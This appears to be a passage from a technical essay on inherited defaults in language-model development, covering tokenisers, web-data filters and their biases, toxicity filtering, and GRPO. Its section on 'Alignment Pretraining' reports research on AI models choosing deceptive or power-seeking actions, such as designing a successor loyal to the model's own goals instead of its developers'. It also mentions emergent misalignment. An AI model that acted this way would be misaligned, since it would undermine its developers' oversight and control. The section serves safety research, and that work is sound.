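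1. The original text is ABABCABCD. Replacing AB with X gives XXCXCD.
2. Replacing XC with Y gives XYYD, so Y now stands for ABC.

Gage recommended the method for its small, fast decompression program and tested it on a system file from Windows 3.1.

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted byte pair encoding to translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). They merged characters instead of bytes and kept the merged pieces as a vocabulary, with the number of merges as the only setting. Suppose a text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice and "new" three times. The first two merges build "lo" and "low", and the next two build "ne" and "new". The tokeniser can then split "newer", which is not in the text, into "new", "e" and "r".

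They also ruled out merges across word boundaries "for efficiency", so that the algorithm could run on a list of distinct words instead of the full text. Most tokenisers in common use still follow this rule. Under it, "New York" can never be a single token, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite*.

OpenAI returned to bytes for GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, made up of 256 single bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a text. Every character consists of bytes, so the tokeniser can represent any text. According to the blog post *GPTF-8*, OpenAI's tokenisers have worked on bytes ever since, and GPT-4o's has 200,019 tokens. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe byte-pair encoding as the "universal method" for learning such vocabularies today.

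Gage's evidence concerned file size, and the method still picks tokens by how well they compress text. Altıntaş and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which compression did not reliably predict how well a language model performed.

### The GPT-2 splitting rule

Before merging anything, GPT-2's tokeniser cuts the text into chunks, and no merge can cross from one chunk to the next. DagsHub hosts a version of the code with explanations by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The rule looks for these patterns in order:

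- one of seven endings after an apostrophe: 's, 't, 're, 've, 'm, 'll or 'd
- a run of letters, with the space before it
- a run of digits, with the space before it
- a run of other symbols, with the space before it
- white space

The first pattern covers only lower-case letters, so "It's" is split into "It" and "'s", but "IT'S" is split into "IT", an apostrophe and "S". OpenAI's programmers noticed this and left a comment in the code, which begins "Should haved added" and names the setting that would have made the rule ignore case.

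Other developers copied both the rule and its comment. They appear in a Hugging Face tokeniser file that the training codebase Megatron-LM includes, in code from Cerebras, and in TextFlint's *Source code for transformers.models.gpt2.tokenization_gpt2*, which reproduces part of Hugging Face's main library. All three copies keep the misspelling "haved". A shared misspelling is much better evidence of copying than a shared number, which two teams could have chosen independently.

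These copies had to keep the flaw to stay compatible with GPT-2. Changing the rule alone would not fix it. None of the 50,000 merges joins the apostrophe to the capital S, because the two were never in the same chunk when OpenAI learned the merges. A fix requires new merges and therefore a new vocabulary. OpenAI made the rule ignore case when it built a new tokeniser for GPT-4.

Altıntaş and colleagues list the splitting rules of 14 widely used tokenisers. Of the 12 not made by OpenAI, five use an OpenAI rule, sometimes with small changes. Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Comma follow GPT-4's rule, Tekken follows GPT-4o's, and Aya still follows GPT-2's, although Aya's vocabulary is five times as large. Some developers reused a whole tokeniser. Meta used GPT-2's for OPT, and MPT-7B-8k and Pythia both use GPT-NeoX-20B's.

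The treatment of numbers has changed more. Under GPT-2's rule, the merges determine how a run of digits is split. In the examples in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), 127 is one token but 677 and 804 are two each. GPT-4's rule cuts digits into groups of three from the left, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7, whereas people group them from the right, as in 1,337. Qwen 3 inherited most of GPT-4's rule but splits numbers into single digits.

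### Why a trained model keeps its tokeniser

The tokeniser gives each token a number, and the model uses that number to look up a row of its embedding matrix. In GPT-2's vocabulary, 262 means " the" and 379 means " at". With another tokeniser the same numbers would stand for other pieces of text, so the model would look up the wrong rows. The output layer also needs one row per token.

For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a model of width $d$, each of these matrices has $V \times d$ weights. In the smallest GPT-2 that is $50{,}257 \times 768$, or about 39 million of the model's 124 million weights. A developer could copy the rows for tokens that both vocabularies share, but the layers above would still receive unfamiliar sequences, since "dogs" might arrive as one token instead of as "dog" and "s". This is lock-in through interrelated parts, and it gets stronger as the developer trains more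 models on the same vocabulary.

The best time to compare tokenisers is therefore before pretraining starts. The usual validation loss is no use for this, because it is an average per token and tokens differ in length. Developers can convert it to bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N_{\text{tokens}}}{N_{\text{bytes}}}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2},$$

where $L$ is the loss per token and the two counts refer to the same text.

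### Fourteen models that differ in the tokeniser

Comparing released models reveals little about their tokenisers, because the models also differ in data, size and training. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 Llama-style models, each with about one billion weights outside the embeddings and a different existing tokeniser. The models started from the same weights, including the embeddings of tokens that appeared in several vocabularies. They trained on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

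The models are less alike than they seem because their vocabularies differ in size. At Llama 3.2 1B's width of 2,048, a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens adds about a billion weights in the embeddings and output layer, while a vocabulary of 259 adds about a million.

The test starts from 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, and another 64 on arithmetic and science. Native speakers translated the 40 questions into the other four languages and altered them in ways that occur in real text. They added spelling mistakes, wrong accents, errors from scanning, and letters typed on a foreign keyboard. They also wrote Chinese and Farsi in Latin letters, put formulas into LaTeX (a typesetting language) and used decorative Unicode characters. The full set has almost 5,000 questions. The score is the share of accuracy a model loses:

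$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy on clean questions} - \text{accuracy on altered questions}}{\text{accuracy on clean questions}}.$$

The last column below is a rough estimate, which multiplies average clean accuracy by the share that remains after the average drop.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Average drop | Clean accuracy | Estimated accuracy on altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.17 | 76% | 63% |
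| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.22 | 86% | 67% |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 0.22 | 83% | 65% |
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.22 | 80% | 62% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 0.22 | 84% | 66% |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 0.24 | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 0.24 | 85% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 0.25 | 84% | 63% |
| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 0.25 | 86% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 0.26 | 86% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 0.26 | 88% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 0.26 | 87% | 64% |
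| Aya | 255,029 | 0.26 | 84% | 62% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.27 | 85% | 62% |

Vocabulary size explains little of this. TokenMonster and Phi-3 have almost equally large vocabularies, but TokenMonster's drop is 0.17 and Phi-3's is 0.25. TokenMonster did best even though its developer built the vocabulary from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, while TokenMonster uses one token for both. It also looks ahead before choosing a token. Altıntaş and colleagues cannot isolate the cause, because existing tokenisers differ in several respects at once.

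XGLM's result has a clearer explanation. Its tokeniser first converts decorative characters to ordinary ones, so its drop on those questions was 0.11, against an average of 0.53. Without that category, its average drop would be about 0.23, the same as for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. However, the tokeniser also turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2 and reduces all white space to single spaces, which removes the indentation from program code.

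Part of the ranking is run-to-run noise. Three runs with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser and different starting weights had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, a spread more than half as wide as that among the 13 tokenisers ranked below TokenMonster. TokenMonster's lead is too large to be noise, but the drops are relative to each model's starting accuracy. The TokenMonster model started with fewer correct answers, and by the table's estimate it answered about as many altered questions correctly as the model with GPT-2's tokeniser.

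ByT5, which has no learned vocabulary and treats each byte as a token, coped well with spelling mistakes because a wrong letter changes only a byte or two. With other tokenisers, a small error can change how a whole phrase is split. When the space is missing from the Turkish "gün sayısı" (number of days), the Llama 3.2 tokeniser produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". Formatting can cause similar problems. All 14 models tested recognised m^3 as a unit of volume in plain text, but only eight did so when it was between LaTeX dollar signs, and only two when the exponent was also in braces.

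Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokeniser design affects robustness more than model size or training length does. Their figures support this less strongly than they suggest. With the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, the average drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and one billion parameters but 0.22 at seven billion, as low as for any tokeniser except TokenMonster. Qwen's own eight-billion-parameter model, which had far more training, had a drop of 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the small model with the same tokeniser, although the two were about equally accurate on clean questions. Decorative characters remained difficult even for the large released models. For the other problems, more training probably helps at least as much as a different tokeniser.

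The researchers also trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the amount of text varied, from 100 gigabytes for ByT5 to 477 for XGLM. When they retrained four of the models on identical text, the average drops ranged only from 0.23 to 0.25. Those four did not include ByT5 and TokenMonster, whose low accuracy on clean questions may come partly from having the least training text.

### Effects on reliability and safety

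An inherited vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely appear in the new model's training data. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins asked GPT-3 models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user, and got unrelated words, evasions and insults. The name was probably common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the text it used to train the models.

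In a model with separate embedding and output matrices, if such a token never occurs in the input, its embedding has a gradient of zero, and under AdamW only weight decay changes it. At a constant learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and a weight decay of 0.1, the embedding shrinks to about 5% of its random starting value after 100,000 steps. In the codebases that exempt embeddings from weight decay, it stays at its starting value. When a user then types the token, the later layers receive a vector that acquired no meaning during training.

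Developers can look for these tokens before training by counting how often each one occurs in the planned text. For a finished model, Sander Land and Max Bartolo showed in 2024 how to find candidates from the weights and confirm them with prompts. They found such tokens in many models. The risk is greatest when the tokeniser was built from different text than the model is trained on, as when a developer uses a vocabulary for 100 languages to train a model on five.

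Tokenisers also divide some languages into many more tokens than others. Altıntaş and colleagues measured this on translations of the same sentences. The table gives the number of tokens in each translation per token of the English version.

| Tokeniser | Chinese | Turkish | Farsi | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.21 | 2.45 | 5.35 | 2.02 |
| TokenMonster | 4.99 | 3.34 | 9.45 | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 1.52 | 1.62 |
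| Qwen 3 | 1.02 | 1.63 | 2.63 | 1.64 |
| XGLM | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.24 |

With GPT-2's tokeniser, a Farsi speaker who pays by the token pays more than five times as much as an English speaker for the same content. Farsi text that fills GPT-2's 1,024-token context conveys only as much as about 190 tokens of English. The newer vocabularies narrow the gap considerably, which is a good reason not to reuse GPT-2's for a multilingual model. However, across all 14 tokenisers, the researchers found no significant correlation between token counts and robustness on their test. TokenMonster, for example, has the most uneven counts in the table but the smallest average drop.

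Altıntaş and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that refusals learned on the usual tokenisation of a text may not carry over when the same text is split into tokens differently.

### Models without a fixed tokeniser

A model that reads bytes directly needs no learned vocabulary, but its sequences are much longer. The byte-level ByT5 uses 4.40 tokens per English word and Llama 3.2's tokeniser uses 1.26, so a byte-level model takes about 3.5 times as many steps to write the same English text. *SpaceByte* (Slagle, 2024) reduces the extra computation by running larger transformer blocks only at certain bytes, such as spaces. Slagle reports that this design closes the performance gap with models that use ordinary tokenisers.

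Newer designs learn where to divide the text. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) and Bolmo, both from 2025, group bytes into longer units inside the network, so most of the computation runs on fewer positions. Bolmo was converted from existing models with ordinary tokenisers instead of being trained from scratch, which suggests that a trained model's tokeniser can be replaced, though with difficulty.

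These models did not show a clear advantage on the TokSuite questions. The one-billion-parameter BLT and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B had the same average drop, 0.21, and answered 73% and 75% of the clean questions correctly. BLT did slightly better than Llama on noisy English and worse on noisy text in other languages. The smaller Bolmo lost 23% of its accuracy on noisy English, more than any of the 14 models in the main comparison, but this drop is hard to interpret because it also did poorly on the clean questions. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that a learned segmentation can have the same weakness as a fixed one, because it too depends on patterns in the training text. The models differ in training data as well as design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of segmentation.

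Developers can also keep the tokeniser and calculate the probability of each next byte from the model's token probabilities, without retraining. Altıntaş and colleagues tried this on their model with Gemma 2's tokeniser. The average drop fell from 0.26 to 0.17, but accuracy on clean questions fell from 86% to 65%. By the same rough estimate, accuracy on altered questions fell from 64% to 54%. The test also took several hours for 40 questions instead of a few minutes.

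## Examining inherited data filters

A developer who downloads a ready-made web dataset inherits someone else's decisions about which pages to throw away. Many of these decisions go back to two sets of rules, one from C4 and the other from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021.

### The rules of C4 and Gopher

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built C4 from one month of Common Crawl. They kept pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English, then applied these rules:

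- keep only lines that have at least three words and end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark
- drop pages with fewer than five sentences
- drop pages that contain any word from a public list of obscene words
- drop pages that contain a curly bracket, a sign of program code, or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum"
- drop lines that contain the word "Javascript"
- keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once

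"Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer" tested C4's filtering rules as a package, training the same model on about 34 billion tokens of C4 and on as much unfiltered English text. C4 gave better results on all seven measures, including 71.4 against 68.0 on SuperGLUE. This supports the rules as a set but doesn't show which of them helped. The test also could not reveal any harm from shrinking the dataset, because training used only a small fraction of either one.

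The Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), gives another set of rules for web pages. A page must meet all of these conditions:

- it has 50 to 100,000 words, with a mean length of 3 to 10 characters
- it has at most one hash sign, and at most one ellipsis, for every ten words
- at most 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, and at most 30% end with an ellipsis
- at least 80% of its words contain a letter
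- it contains at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with"

Another 13 limits concern repetition. For example, a page fails if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or if its most frequent two-word phrase makes up more than 20% of its characters.

Later projects copied the numbers. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a new filtering pipeline, uses the same limits for every condition in the list. *FineWeb2* (2025) builds a separate list of common words for each language but keeps Gopher's minimum of two. Each list contains every word above a set frequency, so the lists differ in length, and the same minimum can be stricter in one language than in another.

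Gopher's filter limits the mean word length, but the version in Dolma, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, calculated the median. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reused Dolma's filtering code and had to correct this. The difference matters for pages with long web addresses. Nine four-letter words and one 80-character address have a median length of 4, which passes, but a mean of 11.6, which fails. *Mangosteen* (2025), a Thai dataset, started from Dolma's version and also lists the median, although its developers adjusted the thresholds for Thai.

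### How Dolma and FineWeb re-tested the rules

The Dolma and FineWeb teams deserve credit for running ablations on the rules they inherited. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on up to 150 billion tokens to compare the rules. C4's punctuation rule alone did better than either the full set of C4 rules or the full set of Gopher rules. Combining it with all the Gopher rules did best, so they adopted that combination.

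In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) compared versions of the data by training two models on each and averaging their scores. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on 28 billion tokens, with different seeds and samples of the text for the two models. Applying a language filter, a list of blocked sites and Gopher's rules at their original thresholds improved the results. The team then added C4's rules separately. The punctuation rule brought the largest gain of any single rule but removed about 30% of all tokens. The other C4 rules combined brought a larger gain than the punctuation rule and removed only about 7%.

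| Rule | Origin | Share removed | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| lines must end in punctuation | C4 | about 30% of tokens | Penedo and colleagues |
| lines must end in punctuation | C4 | 22.7% of characters | Soldaini and colleagues |
| no curly brackets | C4 | 2.8% of tokens | Penedo and colleagues |
| no "lorem ipsum" | C4 | under 0.5% of tokens | Penedo and colleagues |
| 50 to 100,000 words | Gopher | 20.1% of pages | Lucy and colleagues |
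| limits on repetition | Gopher | 13.4% of pages | Lucy and colleagues |
| at least two common words | Gopher | 9.7% of pages | Lucy and colleagues |
| 80% of words contain a letter | Gopher | 3.5% of pages | Lucy and colleagues |
| limits on bullet points | Gopher | 0.04% of pages | Lucy and colleagues |
| all Gopher rules | Gopher | 15.2% of characters | Soldaini and colleagues |

The units matter when comparing these figures, because the 50-word minimum removes many short pages but little text.

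Soldaini and colleagues kept only C4's punctuation rule, while Penedo and colleagues dropped that rule because it removed too much text and kept the others they had tested. Differences in how they extracted the text may explain part of this disagreement. Raffel and colleagues wrote the rule for Common Crawl's plain-text files, which contain many menus and other fragments without punctuation. Penedo and colleagues extracted text from the original pages with a tool that leaves out more of this material, so the rule probably removed more genuine writing from their data.

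They replaced it with a milder rule that drops a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removes 10% of tokens. They also halved Gopher's limit on the share of characters in duplicated lines, from 20% to 10%. To find these thresholds, they compared over 50 statistics between a better and a worse sample of web text, tried 16 candidate rules and kept three. Together the three removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

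The choice of benchmark influenced these results. Penedo and colleagues turned to C4's rules because C4 did better than their own data on HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a short everyday description. They valued HellaSwag because its scores vary little between runs. Soldaini and colleagues used eight benchmarks and also featured HellaSwag in their main results. Because HellaSwag is built on ordinary sentences, it probably favours rules that keep them.

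A filter can improve a model's results on one test and worsen them on another. FineWeb-Edu, a subset that Penedo and colleagues selected with a classifier for educational value, keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Training on this subset instead of FineWeb raised accuracy on ARC's science questions from 46% to 57%. But the resulting model was generally worse than the FineWeb model at predicting tweets in African American English and text from Reddit.

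### Filtering with more computing power

The models in these ablations never came close to running out of filtered text. In May 2026, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the opposite situation, in which a developer has plenty of computing power but limited text. They defined the value of a dataset $D$ as the lowest loss that any amount of training on it can reach:

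$$\mathcal{L}^\star(D) = \min_{M,N}\; \ell\big(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $M$ the number of parameters, $N$ the number of training steps and $\ell$ the loss of the finished model.

They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from a copy of Common Crawl that predates 2023 and made five filtered versions of it. The share of tokens left was:

| Filter | Tokens left |
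|---|---|
| Gopher's common-word rule | 50.4% |
| Gopher's limits on repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (the three filters above and similar ones) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The common-word rule removes half the tokens here but under 10% of pages in Lucy and colleagues' test. This is mainly because the raw crawl used here contains many languages, while the pages in their test were already in English. How much a filter removes therefore depends on the steps before it.

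Mohri and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, tuning the number of steps and the weight decay. At 15 million parameters, unfiltered text did worse than most of the five filtered versions and showed no sign of catching up. From 330 million parameters upwards, it beat all five after enough training. The researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and synthetic educational texts, all of which are clean text, so the choice of tests if anything gives the filters an advantage.

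Repetition explains much of the result. The strictest filter leaves only 14 million tokens, so a training run of one billion tokens repeats them about 70 times, and the model starts to memorise them. The unfiltered sample offers far more new text. Even very bad text was useful. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, up to four times the volume of the original sample, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than without them. They suggest that a model can still learn from which words occur together.

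When more text is available, models need much more training before unfiltered data gives better results than filtered data. With a one-billion-parameter model, unfiltered data outperformed RefinedWeb-filtered data after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over two billion, or ten passes over ten billion. Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to the 240 trillion tokens in their copy of Common Crawl. They estimate that leaving the data unfiltered would become the best choice at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. The estimate is very uncertain because it extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times as large as any they tested. They also used only dense models, without post-training, and their small samples contained fewer duplicates than the full crawl would.

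Filtering therefore still makes sense for developers who have more text than they can train on. But the best strictness depends on the budget, and the inherited thresholds come from small tests. Training takes roughly $6MN$ operations if $N$ now counts tokens, so one of Penedo and colleagues' filter tests used

$$6 \times 1.71\times10^{9} \times 28\times10^{9} \approx 2.9\times10^{20},$$

less than a millionth of the largest runs. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that choices based on one-billion-parameter models may not suit larger ones. A developer can check this by comparing a strict and a loose version of a filter at three or more model sizes, with the same number of passes over the text as in the planned run. If the strict version's advantage shrinks as the models grow, its threshold is probably too strict for the full run.

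### Whose pages the filters remove

Benchmarks do not show whose writing a filter removes. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated C4 without its filter for obscene words and compared the two versions. The filter's word list was originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. By their count, it removed about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for those that stayed. This is to be expected, because a single listed word removes a page and long pages contain more words.

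Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 31% of the documents were in groups about sex, and other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a small sample and found that 36% of the documents that mentioned "gay" and 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

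Dodge and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each document was written in. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The exact rates are uncertain because the model was trained on tweets and assigned very few web documents to the first two groups. The gap is still large enough to be a strong reason against the list, and they recommend not using such lists at all.

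*Scaling Language Models*, the Gopher paper, cites the finding as its reason for using Google's SafeSearch filter instead of a word list. But developers who stop applying a rule themselves can still inherit its effects from a dataset they reuse. LLaMA's training mix and Dolma both include C4. Unless their developers used the version without the word list, both are missing the text it removed.

Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on one page from each of 10.3 million websites, and used each site's separate "about" page to identify its owner's interests, occupation and location. Gopher's rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% of those from law firms' sites, probably because shops and portfolios rely on pictures and short product descriptions. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Contrary to the researchers' expectations,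 the rules removed slightly fewer pages by individuals than by organisations.

Quality classifiers favoured certain topics more strongly. One of the ten filters imitated LLaMA's, which favours pages similar to those that Wikipedia cites. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, they kept 28% of news and media pages. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth removed 21% of pages from personal blogs and about a quarter of those by quilters and home inspectors. A "quality" score therefore partly measures how similar a page's topics are to those in the reference text.

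Language filters also removed some English. One widely used detector was 2.4 times as likely to reject a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the rejected pages mixed English with another language, and others contained local names that the detector misclassified as foreign text.

Neither study trained models with and without the missing pages, so the effect of their removal on a model's behaviour is unknown. A developer can at least repeat Dodge and colleagues' method with little effort by saving and reading a sample of what each filter removes.

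### Toxic text in pretraining

Filters for toxic text have a more obvious safety purpose, but their effects are mixed. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two datasets, C4 and the Pile. To test toxicity filters, they scored every document with Perspective, a tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text insulting, obscene or threatening. They then removed documents that scored above various thresholds.

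Stricter filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning for that task. A model that has rarely seen insults has less chance to learn what they look like, which is a disadvantage for content moderation. The models that recognised toxic text best were trained on data from the reverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

Toxicity filters also affected ordinary question answering. The table shows the average change for models trained on C4 with the filter, compared with models trained on C4 without it.

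| Documents removed | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 |

Having less text could explain part of the loss, but the reverse filter in the last row also removed text and improved the results. By contrast, Soldaini and colleagues generally got better benchmark scores with a stricter threshold for removing toxic sentences from Dolma. That threshold removed about a third of the text, so they chose a looser one to keep the dataset large. They used a different classifier and different benchmarks, and removed single sentences where Longpre and colleagues removed whole documents. A developer therefore cannot assume that either result will hold for another filter.

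Quality filters can make a model's output more toxic. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 9% of C4 that a classifier rated lowest, question answering improved by 2.5 on average, but the models also produced more toxic text. Toxic writing is often well written. In the Pile, for example, books were among the sources with both the highest quality scores and the most toxic content. A developer who looked only at question answering would adopt the filter and not notice the rise in toxicity.

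A 2025 paper by Li and colleagues gives another reason to keep some toxic text. As Mohri and colleagues summarise it, pretraining on such text gives a model a better internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove during post-training. If this holds for large models, filtering out toxic text could make the base model look safer but the finished model less safe. Developers should therefore compare filters again after post-training, giving each model the same safety training.

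### Pretraining on text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what its pretraining text says about AI. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model acting as an AI assistant might take its idea of the role from this text.

The researchers compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents.

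- The unfiltered model used the text as it was.
- For the filtered model, a list of terms flagged most documents about AI, 9.3% of the web text, and the researchers replaced them with repeated documents on other subjects.
- A third model saw the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- A fourth saw the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well.

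To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers a good and a bad action. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. None covered the situations in the textbook questions, so those questions tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

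| Pretraining text | Bad action chosen, article questions | Bad action chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that negative text makes models worse is weaker. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the bad action 50% of the time. The unfiltered model chose it 45% of the time, which may be partly because it didn't understand the questions. Adding negative text only raised that rate to about what guessing would produce, and it made no difference on the textbook questions.

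All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. Both stages included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action on 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model given positive documents. The model given extra negative text ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be the effect Li and colleagues described, in which early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to correct.

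The positive documents also worked when the researchers added them late. A model that saw about 500 million tokens of them at the end of pretraining chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after post-training. The model that saw more than ten times as many, spread throughout pretraining, did so 13.2% of the time. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing base model.

Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the positive documents ran through all of pretraining, and to 47% when they came late. Tice and colleagues call the drop minimal, but accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks, ARC-Easy and PIQA, fell by 11 percentage points when the documents ran throughout. Some of this could be noise, because each model was trained only once.

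The models chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools. At 6.9 billion parameters, they are too weak to be tested on such tasks. The textbook questions were new to the models, but the same AI system wrote both sets of questions in the same format. Positive documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment after narrow harmful fine-tuning. The results are good evidence that pretraining text changes how a model says an AI should act, but much weaker evidence about what a capable model would do.

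### Leaving safety to post-training

Developers usually choose pretraining data to make models capable and leave most safety work to post-training. This is also an inherited default, though it has practical advantages. Post-training is much cheaper to repeat, and developers can use it to respond to problems they find in the finished model. However, the experiments above show that identical post-training does not make different base models equally safe.

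Tice and colleagues' results do not show that post-training is unable to do the job. The safety examples in their post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas their test covered deception and power-seeking, a mismatch they acknowledge. The positive pretraining documents dealt with exactly the kind of situation in the test. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison would put the same positive examples into post-training and see whether they work as well there.

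The case for intervening during pretraining is stronger for dangerous knowledge. Tice and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) as finding that rigorous filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of chosen technical topics. Lang and colleagues' unlearning experiments showed that knowledge a developer tries to remove later often returns after further training. A model that never learned the material has nothing to recover, although someone could still teach it the material or supply it in a prompt.

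Filtering therefore suits some safety goals better than others. Removing instructions for making a weapon denies the model information that few users need. Removing insults or stories about treacherous AI also takes away examples of what the model should recognise and avoid. Tice and colleagues found in their tests that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and they suggest combining the two by filtering selectively.

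If Mohri and colleagues are right about scale, developers will have less and less reason to filter data to reduce loss as computing power grows, which will make separate safety filters more important. Their experiments did not measure toxic output, refusals or dangerous knowledge. A developer who drops an old quality filter because its effect on loss no longer justifies it may also remove a safety measure that nobody had recognised. Before dropping the filter, the developer should train two smaller models, one with it and one without, give both the same post-training, and compare their safety-relevant behaviour as well as their loss.

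## Examining the defaults of post-training

Post-training directly shapes how a model answers, so a poor default at this stage can lead to behavior that users notice. The inherited fine-tuning settings that weakened refusals were one example. Reinforcement learning has clearer ones, where developers share a few codebases and loss functions, and models learn from text that they or earlier models wrote.

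### Dividing the loss by the length of the answer

Many developers train reasoning models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An older method, PPO, uses a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question, which takes less memory, as Shen, Luo and colleagues explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

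1. The model writes $G$ answers $o_1,\dots,o_G$ to one question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward $R_i$, usually 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, by maximising

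$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big).$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the answer, $\epsilon$ limits how much an update can gain by changing that ratio, and $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

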